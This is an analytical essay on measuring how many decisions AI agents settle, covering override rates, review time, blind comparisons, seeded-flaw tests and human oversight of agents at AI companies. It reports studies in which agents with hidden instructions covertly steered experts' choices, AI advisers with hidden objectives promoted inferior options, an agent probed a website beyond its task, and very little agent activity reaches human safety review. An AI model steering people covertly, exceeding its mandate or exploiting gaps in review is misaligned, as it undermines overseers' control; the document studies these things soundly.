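The override rate is still useful, because most organisations already have the data and it puts a fairly firm upper limit on the AI's share of decisions. When a user rejects a command, the AI's proposal doesn't take effect, so the AI didn't settle that decision. A 3% override rate therefore means that the AI settled at most 97% of these permission decisions.

Comparing rejection rates within one product can reveal a little more. Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably right, but plans may also be wrong more often, because the agent can easily misinterpret what the user wants, while a single command is often a routine step such as listing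 the files in a folder.

Two older cases from Europe show how hard it is to interpret a low rate of disagreement. Advisers at Poland's job centres changed about 0.6% of the profiles that an algorithm assigned to job seekers. Staff in Catalonia's prison service disagreed with about 3% of the ratings from RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending.

The Polish figure partly reflects pressure from local managers not to override, but it could also understate the advisers' influence. The algorithm scored answers that advisers entered while interviewing job seekers. An adviser who wanted a different profile could have entered a different answer, and the log would contain no override.

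The Catalan figure can't mean that the ratings were right 97% of the time, since nobody can predict reoffending that well. The staff may not have been careless, though. A prison psychologist may read the whole file and suspect that some ratings are wrong, but if she can't tell which ones, she has no good reason to change any of them. Aghion and Tirole would say that the tool has real authority in that case, however long she spends reading.

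### Review time

The best-known case in which the speed of review was the evidence involves Cigna, an American health insurer. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Software flagged claims for treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

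An average can hide a few careful reviews. If the doctors had studied one claim in every hundred for two minutes and spent no time on the other 99, the average would also have been 1.2 seconds. But a result from probability theory, Markov's inequality, limits how many careful reviews there could have been:

share of files open for at least t seconds ≤ average time / t

If a doctor needs at least 30 seconds to review a claim, an average review time of 1.2 seconds means that at most 1.2/30, or 4%, of the claims got a real review. An analyst could therefore class at least 96% of the denials as formalities without interviewing any doctors. The software was a simple matching program, so these denials would count towards a share of automated decisions but hardly towards a share of AI decisions.

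The inequality is useless for slower reviewers. If a clerk averages three minutes a file and needs only 30 seconds, the formula gives a maximum of 600%, which rules out nothing. She may have read every file, or left each one open while she answered email.

Researchers can find out what reviewers do with their time by asking them to think aloud. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals with varying experience of data science, who used the same AI agent on the same hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised what the agent produced, but they finished less. The study is small, and the participants chose how much to delegate, so it can't establish that delegating caused the errors. It suggests,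 though, that an employer who rewards completed work will tend to discourage review.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a different measure, the time a company takes to deal with suspicious behaviour by an AI agent. It is the sum of the times from the agent's action to an automatic alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. This measures how promptly people act, not how carefully they think. It still matters for a count, because whatever the agent did in the meantime took effect before anyone had decided about it. A queue can make the delay very long. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 alerts from one incident would take almost two years to review.

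### Blind and informed judgements

A more direct way to measure the AI's influence is to find out what reviewers would have decided without it. Some reviewers judge cases "blind", before or without seeing the AI's answer, and the analyst compares their decisions with those of reviewers who have seen it.

Let b be the share of cases in which blind reviewers reach the AI's answer, and i the share in which informed reviewers do. If nobody reacts to the AI by moving away from its answer, then i − b is the share of all decisions that its answer changed, and

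(i − b) / (1 − b)

is the share of disagreements that it won. Take two banks whose clerks both approve 97% of a model's proposals. At the first, blind clerks agree with the model 95% of the time, so the model changes 2% of the decisions. At the second, blind clerks agree 70% of the time. There the model changes 27% of the decisions and wins nine out of ten disagreements. The override rate is 3% at both.

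A small gap doesn't prove that the review is real, however. A clerk might agree with the model 95% of the time when she can't see its answers, but approve everything unread once she can. The gap would be only 5 percentage points, even though the model would be settling every case. The comparison measures how many outcomes the AI changed, which can be far fewer than the number it settled.

Researchers can make the comparison within the same person. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by five to eight, and moved preferences by up to 38 percentage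 points on the financial questions, yet most people still called them helpful. This design may understate the AI's influence on real reviewers, since people who have just committed to a view might be reluctant to drop it.

Asking reviewers how much the AI influenced them is a poor substitute for the experiment, because they may not report its influence accurately. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. The article also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled were significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people is a small group, but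 the result is a reason not to assume that experts review an AI's output independently.

### The "Who's Aligned to Whom?" experiment

Blind comparisons have a practical problem when an AI agent does most of the work, because an analyst working alone does a different job from one supervising an agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by giving everyone an agent and randomising which answer the agent favoured.

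They recruited people who analyse data for a living. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the total as 61, of whom 50 used the AI and 11 chose to work without it. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing caused another. Among the 50, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But they were new to the subject, and nearly a third had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

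Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advice service for its members. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and to end it otherwise, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code and had to make five decisions:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
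|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that signed up | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

Any of the first four choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

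For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the instructions, and none guessed. Each decision could then be compared between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. If the agents had no influence, analysts would have chosen their agent's option about half the time.

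On the four analytical decisions, they chose it 86% of the time. That figure shouldn't go into a count as it stands, because some analysts would have picked the same option anyway. Let a be the share of decisions in which the agent's preference settles the matter, and assume that the analyst otherwise chooses without regard to it and so matches it half the time. Then

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.86

and a is 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues arrive at the same number directly, since the agent's preference raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

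It is less clear what the 72% is a share of. An analyst who hears an argument for measuring yield per hectare, thinks it over and agrees has arguably made up her own mind. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people "were persuaded or went along". KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These look very much like formalities. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, 60% switched. When the agent agreed with them, the rate was 53 percentage points lower, or about 7%. An analyst who drops a stated view after hearing a counterargument is at least paying attention. A strict count of formalities might start at around 39% of the analytical decisions, while a count based on influence would come to 72%.

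The agent influenced the analysts mostly by presenting one side. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 77% of the decisions it stated its preference before the analyst took a position. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. Iqbal's experts seem to have been more resistant, perhaps because they were looking for invalid solutions. In the farming task both options were defensible, so the analysts' expertise gave them fewer grounds to object.

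Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. An auditor who reads a detailed written justification, which many organisations would accept as proof of independent review, may therefore be reading the AI's own arguments.

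The result warrants caution. The agent was instructed to take sides, unlike an ordinary agent. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But ordinary agents aren't neutral. When the agent had no assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips revealed an influence that would normally be much harder to detect, because an agent that always prefers the same option leaves no comparison group.

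Deferring to the agent may also have been sensible. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they chose to, so this isn't a randomised comparison. But if the gap in error rates is even roughly right, analysts had good reason to trust the agent's code, and they may have extended that trust to questions where they had no such reason.

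### Advice that changes little

The agent had less direct effect on the fifth decision. Its preference raised the probability that an analyst would recommend a given policy by 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). With 50 people, the true effect could be substantial or almost zero. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

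*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial, in which a risk assessment made little difference, on average, to a judge's bail decisions. The assessment applied a simple formula to the defendant's age and criminal history, and came with a recommendation. The judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw it in about half of nearly 1,900 cases, chosen effectively at random.

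An average near zero can hide changes in opposite directions, and Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs that the assessment led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky. The trial also covered only one court and a tool much simpler than a current AI agent. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that people automatically follow a machine. The judge had the case file, long experience with such decisions and a score that came with no arguments. The farming analysts were new to the subject, and their agent both did the work and argued for its own choices. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, although no experiment has varied them one at a time in both settings.

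### Seeded flaws

Planting deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones, known as a seeded-flaw test, measures s, the quantity that the override rate can't isolate.

Other industries have for years tested reviewers with planted cases whose answers are already known. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport staff's X-ray screens while they check real luggage. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients or face sanctions. The organisers know the test samples' results, but the laboratory doesn't.

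The largest published test of this kind on people who approve an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a special test environment, and each saw a series of permission prompts. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.)

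The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Habit or fatigue is the likely cause if the command appeared at random points, but if it tended to appear later for people who clicked quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between the testers.

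Ordinary users approved 97% of commands. The 3% they rejected are weak evidence of safety review, because most were probably rejected for other reasons, such as a user wanting the task done differently. If every rejected command had been dangerous, and users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, then about 22% of all commands (0.03/0.136) would have to be dangerous, which is hard to believe.

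The result doesn't establish that 86% of real approvals are empty. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that even a user who caught three times as many would miss most of them.

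Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to use seeded flaws in two ways. The first is to plant them throughout the work of AI agents, for example as a code change with a hidden security hole, and to report the share that both automatic monitors and people miss. They note that companies have tested their monitors this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the staff behind those monitors. The combined figure could hide that human review isn't working. If monitors catch 90% of the flaws and people catch none of the rest, the company misses 10%, which may look respectable. Anyone who wants to know who decides would need a separate figure for the share of the remaining flaws that people catch.

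Their second proposal concerns decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model. The company would plant flawed AI proposals among these decisions and report how many the responsible person overrides. They cite the finding that people chose their agent's option 86% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the proposal than it seems, because both options in that experiment were defensible. A reviewer could easily accept an agent's preferred statistical method and still refuse to deploy a dangerous model. Planting flawed proposals also wouldn't have detected the agent's influence in the farming trial, because following the agent wasn't a mistake.

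Planted cases are also hard to use when decisions are rare. If a bank plants 100 bad loans and the clerk catches 30, her true catch rate probably lies between about 21% and 39%. But a company might approve only five large training runs a year. It can't slip 100 false proposals in among those five, and executives who received even a few would soon learn to expect them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in practice, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. For rare decisions, realistic practice cases might work better, even though the reviewer would know they were practice.

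### What each measure would need before it could enter a count

Interpreting an override rate would require a second opinion on the proposals that the reviewer approved. Independent experts could re-examine a random sample of these, along with the ones she rejected. If the sample suggests that 2% of her 9,700 approvals were wrong, she missed about 194 errors. If 100 of her 300 rejections were justified, she caught 100 errors out of about 294, or 34%. This method gives a catch rate without planting errors, but it only works where the experts can agree on what was wrong, as they could for most payslips but few research directions.

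Using review time as the measure would require the time spent on each file and a defensible minimum for each kind of case. Timing the fastest reviewers who still do well on practice cases could provide that minimum. Even then, the measure could give only a lower limit for the share of decisions delegated to AI.

A blind comparison would need to randomly select the cases that reviewers decide without the AI, and someone would have to accept the drawbacks of deciding those cases the old way. It would also need a rule for when persuasion counts as delegation. In the farming trial, the figure is 72% if changing someone's choice is enough, and much lower if the person must also have failed to think about it. More data can't settle which rule to use. If an organisation has relied on AI for years, its staff may also have lost the skill to judge cases alone, and their blind decisions would then no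 longer show what people could have decided before.

The planted flaws would need to resemble the AI's real errors, and the analyst would need to know what share of them an attentive reviewer catches, because attentive people also miss things. Suppose a reviewer catches a share k of the planted flaws in files she really reads and none in files she doesn't. If she catches a share s overall, she reads s/k of the files. If k is 0.6, the clerk who caught 30 bad loans out of 100 read half her files.

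None of these methods can classify every approval, so the analyst would have to calculate the AI share using an estimated probability that each decision was delegated, rather than a one or zero. Suppose the clerk rejected 300 of 10,000 proposals and approved 9,700. Each approval would count as half a delegated decision, and the AI share would be about 49%. If k, the share of planted bad loans an attentive clerk would catch, were 0.4 instead, the clerk would have read three-quarters of the files and the AI share would be about 24%. If k were 0.9, it would be about 65%. An auditor who plants bad loans but never finds out k can therefore only say that the AI share is between about 24% and 65%.

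## Whether being able to step in counts as deciding

Suppose the bank in the car loan example stops asking its clerk to approve loans. Each file the model passes now appears on her screen, and the software pays out after an hour unless she stops it. Nobody signs off, so the narrow definition counts every payment as the AI's decision. Her manager might object that the clerk could have stopped any of those payments and chose not to, which makes the decisions hers.

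People often supervise AI agents without approving each step. An agent may take dozens of steps in a row, though someone could stop it.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is in a similar position. She can prevent a crash, and most people would hold her partly responsible for one, but the learner still chooses when to change lanes. The clerk's power is also narrow, because she can use her hour to stop a loan but not to lend to somebody the model refused. A person who interrupts a coding agent can do more, because he can give it new instructions.

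### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use this power, drawing on data from the company's public API and from Claude Code. Through the API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software, Anthropic could see agents at thousands of organisations, but only one tool call (a single action, such as running a command) at a time. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software work.

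Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

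Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, as long as they can step in at the important moments. It advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In September, Anthropic made its ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions one of three measures it publishes about its AI development.

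The trial in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands supports the view that approving each step can be a poor safeguard. But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. A new user who refuses a command when the agent asks has no need to interrupt it. Suppose he gets three requests per turn and refuses 3% of them. If his refusals are independent, he overrules the agent in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³), before counting any interruptions. A user who switches from approving to supervising may therefore overrule the agent less often overall, even though he interrupts it nearly twice as often.

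Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

Many interruptions don't overrule anything. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, and in 32% the user was adding missing technical context or correcting the agent. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

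Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public API. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks and 67% for calls on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes less practical when there are more steps.

A human "in the loop in some way" may have done much less than approve the call, so we can't conclude that AI settled 27% of these actions and people settled the rest. In a sample Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates upper bounds on human involvement.

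That suggests at least 27% of the calls had nobody involved, but the true share could be lower, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps, so the 73% is a share of actions and is a poor guide to the share of organisations or tasks.

### Who chose, and who could have stopped it

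Four months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to either the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

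This method does not count being able to step in as deciding. If Claude chooses a file while a user watches, the classifier attributes the choice to Claude, even though the user could have interrupted at any moment. The February study was mostly about whether people can prevent harm, while the June study was about who picked the option, which seems the better question for counting decisions.

However, someone who watches a choice, could change it and deliberately lets it stand has also made a decision. Such decisions are hard to identify because a supervisor who deliberately holds back leaves the same record as one who is away.

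### How little of the activity people review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity inside AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review. For OpenAI, they infer a figure between 0.001% and 0.01%. IT Brief UK reports that over five months, about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those 1,000 came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, so people reviewed even fewer real cases.

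Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most one transcript in a million. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so they inferred it from the automatic checks, which flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people review 50.

These figures are compatible with the 73% from the public API because they cover only dedicated safety review, which leaves out the researcher who started the agent and reads its results. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input, so its staff are still involved. Reviewing a tiny share may even be enough for safety if the 50 transcripts are the right ones.

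The figures do undermine the broader claim that being able to step in counts as deciding. If Anthropic's safety reviewers have access to all 100 million transcripts, they could in principle object to anything in them. But they know what is in very few of them, so it would be strange to say that they had decided to let each action stand.

### Delay as unintended delegation

An agent keeps working while people find out what it has done. Pistillo and colleagues therefore describe the time staff take to review and fix a problem as a window of "temporary, unintentional Handoff", where "Handoff" is their term for delegating AI research to agents. In their example, an OpenAI incident, the window lasted about 2 hours and 48 minutes, from the agent's action to the end of the run. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 1,000 further actions in that time.

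Routine reviews can take much longer. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A reviewer who reads about an action six days later may be able to reverse it, but she had no part in the decision to take it.

Whether the window is a period of delegation depends on what the agent does in it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a program, and it also starts probing another company's website. The agent made both choices, but the researcher authorized only the testing. Counting the probing as delegated would make a security failure look like a choice to trust the agent, and leaving it out of the count would hide the failure. It would be better to report such actions separately, as decisions that an AI system made without authority.

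"Unintentional" seems too generous a word for actions within the agent's mandate. A company that knows its reviews take days and keeps its agents running anyway has accepted days of unreviewed work, so it has delegated those decisions in the ordinary sense.

### When a power to stop amounts to control

The bank manager's claim about his clerk could still be right, depending on whether she can see what is wrong with a loan, has time to act before the payment is hard to undo, and uses her power to step in.

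An experiment with programmers shows that faults are harder to catch when automatic checks miss them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the checks fail, or had a fault that the checks missed. Participants could read, test and edit all the code, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that the checks missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

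The participants were working on invented tasks, and only seven of them were advanced programmers. But professionals seem to rely on the same signals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers adopt shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. It also found that oversight takes at least four forms: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Of these, only watching depends on being able to stop the agent midway. A developer who plans the work with the agent has a better claim to have made the decision than one who only watches, because she helps to choose the option.

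Time matters most for actions that people can't undo. In the February study, only 0.8% of tool calls on the public API appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). The chance is low for any single action but grows over a long run. In the June study, each prompt in Claude Code set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and spread evenly, a run of 10 would include at least one about 8% of the time, and a run of 100 about 55% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so most long runs would be safer than this and a few much riskier.

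The clerk's hour therefore gives her considerable control if she can stop the money before it leaves the bank. A list of yesterday's loans informs her but gives her hardly any control.

Actual use is the hardest condition to check, for the same reason that a low override rate is hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a single success may be enough to make someone less vigilant.

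Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem gets worse with time. As a system becomes more capable, its supervisors get less practice at the work, lose the skills that oversight requires, and are less able to take over when the system fails. Having an overseer therefore doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research. The rising interruptions in Claude Code are some evidence against its argument, although those users had months of experience rather than years.

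Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to approve every step either. They recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Anthropic asks developers to build tools that make agents easier to watch and redirect. Mitchell and colleagues differ from Anthropic mainly in how much they think it takes to keep a person able to intervene, which for them includes regular practice at doing the task without AI.

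Weakness in any one of the three conditions limits the clerk's control, because they multiply:

share of bad loans stopped = v × t × u

Here v is the share of bad loans whose fault is visible on her screen, t is the share of those loans she looks at within the hour, and u is the share of these she stops. If v is 50%, t is 80% and u is 75%, she stops 30% of the bad loans, although she had the power to stop them all.

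Suppose 10,000 loans reach her screen in a year, and she properly checks 2,000 of them in time and stops 50. If the power to stop a loan makes the decision hers, the AI share is zero. Under the narrow definition it is 99.5%, because 9,950 loans went out without a sign-off. If only the 2,000 she checked count as hers, it is 80%. The 80% figure seems the most defensible, though the bank would need good evidence of which files she had really checked.

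### When another AI system does the checking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives as one reason for letting users skip approval requests that constant requests tire people until they stop paying close attention. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces the user's approval. Suppose a user who approved 1,000 commands a week, but read only 200 of them, switches to an AI check. The narrow AI share, which counts only commands that no person approved, rises from zero to 100%. The share that also counts commands approved without reading rises from 80% to 100%. The user's work may well be safer after the switch, so a higher AI share needn't mean more danger.

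A clerk's rejection of the model's proposal takes the decision out of the numerator, but a rejection by a second AI system should not, because AI still settled the decision. IT之家 reports that at Anthropic an automatic check blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions analysed from August. An analyst who treated these blocks as human rejections would credit people with at least 21,000 decisions that no person made. That would barely change AI's share of a billion decisions, but the same mistake would matter a lot at a bank where a second model rejected one proposal in five.

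Counting each check as a separate decision would distort the share in the other direction. If people at a company make 100 decisions a day and agents make 900, the AI share is 90%. If the company then adds an AI check to each of the agents' decisions and the analyst counts the checks too, the share rises to 1,800 out of 1,900, or about 95%, even though people still make the same 100 decisions. It is simpler to treat a check as part of the action it checks.

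Choosing which cases people see is different, because it determines whether a person decides at all. At Anthropic, automated filtering helps narrow about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to the 50 or so that people review. An agent makes a similar choice on a smaller scale when it decides whether to ask the user a question. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and in 35% of its stops it offered them a choice between approaches. The user chose the approach, but Claude had judged that the question was worth asking. A count of the questions people answered would omit those the agent settled itself.

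Pistillo and colleagues expect slow human reviews to push companies towards letting AI agents intervene directly, for instance by ending another agent's run. They want companies to report AI-resolved alerts separately, with their own response times. Otherwise, a company could appear to supervise its agents more promptly just by taking people out of the process. If AI resolves 99 of every 100 alerts in one minute each and people take three hours over the other, the average response time is under three minutes.

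## What counts as one decision, and how much each should weigh

Researchers at Cornell University asked 139 staff and students how many decisions they made about food each day, and the average guess was 15. When the researchers asked the same people when, where and how much they ate and drank, and who had made each choice, the average came to 221 a day, according to Medical Xpress (2006). Later accounts give 154 people and about 226 decisions. Wansink and Sobal (2006) made the count of more than 200 famous in *Environmental Persuaders and the 200 Daily Food Decisions*, and thought people overlooked most of those decisions.

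In *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025) argue that the way the researchers asked the questions inflated the number. People tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately than when they estimate the whole, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* adds that such figures can falsely suggest that people have no conscious control over their eating.

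The total also depends on which questions the researcher asks, so better memories wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a man has three meals, three snacks and four drinks in a day. If the researcher counts each as one decision, he made ten. If she asks when, what, how much, where and with whom for each, he made at least 50. She could reach 221 by asking more detailed questions, such as about the bread, the filling and the second biscuit. The guess of 15 isn't the right answer either, because nobody told the participants what to count. Claassen and colleagues say that existing theories of decision-making give little guidance on how to define or count food decisions.

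### From one job to a billion decisions

The count for AI agents also depends on the unit chosen. In Anthropic's June study of Claude Code, a typical session had about four turns of around ten actions each, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. A session could therefore count as one task, about four instructions or about 40 actions. If every choice of wording or code counts, it could be thousands of decisions.

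Even "one task" isn't a fixed unit. Wheatley notes that agents now pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents. If an agent splits a job into 30 parts and gives each to a sub-agent, a count of tasks might rise from 1 to 31, although the customer asked for and received only one thing.

The largest published number of this kind comes from Anthropic, which analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to IT之家. An automatic check screened them, so a "decision" here is probably a single action. At the rates in the June study, a billion actions would be about 100 million instructions or 25 million sessions. Anthropic's own agents probably work longer at a time than its customers' agents, so the number of separate jobs could be far smaller. If people at the company made a million decisions that month, counting each action as a decision would put the AI share at 99.9%. Yet Anthropic's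 automation index rated none of its AI research and development as fully autonomous that month.

The unit can also change the share within a single session. On average, Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions in the June study and 80% of the execution decisions. If p is the fraction of all decisions that concern planning, then roughly

AI share = 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p)

With equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, the share is 55%. With nine execution decisions for each planning decision, it is 75%. Planning a feature might involve five choices however closely the analyst looks, but writing it involves hundreds if she counts every line of code. Counting in finer units therefore moves the share towards 80%, even though the user and Claude have done the same things.

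Counting actions also gives more weight to the sessions in which the AI has the most control. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. If a sample had one session of each kind, with the same number of turns, Claude would control the planning in half of the sessions, but that session would contain about two-thirds of the actions.

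Long, repetitive work has the same effect on a larger scale. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls in Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, partly because agents make many calls in a row when they repeatedly edit files.

Suppose a company's agents handle 90 refunds, which take ten calls each, and ten coding jobs, which take 90 calls each. If staff decide every refund and nobody oversees the coding, the AI's share of decisions is 10% if each job counts as one decision and 50% if each call does. An analyst who has only the calls can't convert one figure into the other without knowing which calls belong to the same job. Anthropic was in this position with its public API.

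Tool calls are still a good unit for some purposes, such as when a security team wants to know how many actions could have gone wrong. But they are a poor unit for tracking delegation over time, because a better model may finish the same job in fewer calls. Its share of calls could then fall even as its owner trusts it with more work.

For most purposes, the best unit is probably one that the people affected would recognise as a single outcome, such as one refund or one finished change to a program. That unit stays the same when a developer reorganises the agent's work, but it hides smaller choices, some of which matter a great deal, such as which customer records the agent copies along the way.

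### The shortlist problem

Choosing a recognisable outcome doesn't settle every case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, an AI system cuts them to a shortlist of ten, and a manager interviews the ten and hires one. Nobody at the company looks at the other 990.

If the unit is the applicant, the AI decided 990 cases and the manager decided ten, so the AI share is 99%. If the unit is the vacancy, the only decision was whom to hire, and the manager made it, so the AI share is zero. If the unit is the stage of the process, the AI made one of two decisions, so its share is 50%.

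It is also possible to treat the hire as one decision and give the AI part of it. One way is to measure how far each step narrows the field on a logarithmic scale:

AI's part = log(1,000/10) / log(1,000/1) = 2/3

The AI reduced the field by a factor of 100, and the manager reduced it by a factor of ten. Splitting the AI's work into more stages wouldn't change its share, so this measure avoids one of the problems with counting steps. But it treats all 1,000 applicants as real contenders. If only 20 of them had a licence that the job requires, and the AI chose its ten from those, it narrowed the field only from 20 to ten. Its share would then be log 2 / log 20, or about 23%.

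Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse processes like this one under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. They identify five complications, and all of them arise with the shortlist:

- A process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. The ten finalists got a human decision and the other 990 did not.
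- It is unclear where the decision is. It could be the score, the cut to ten or the final choice.
- The effect on an applicant could mean what might have happened to her or only what did happen.
- An early automated step can rule out later outcomes even if a person makes the final choice. The manager can't hire somebody she never sees.
- Attention to the final step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

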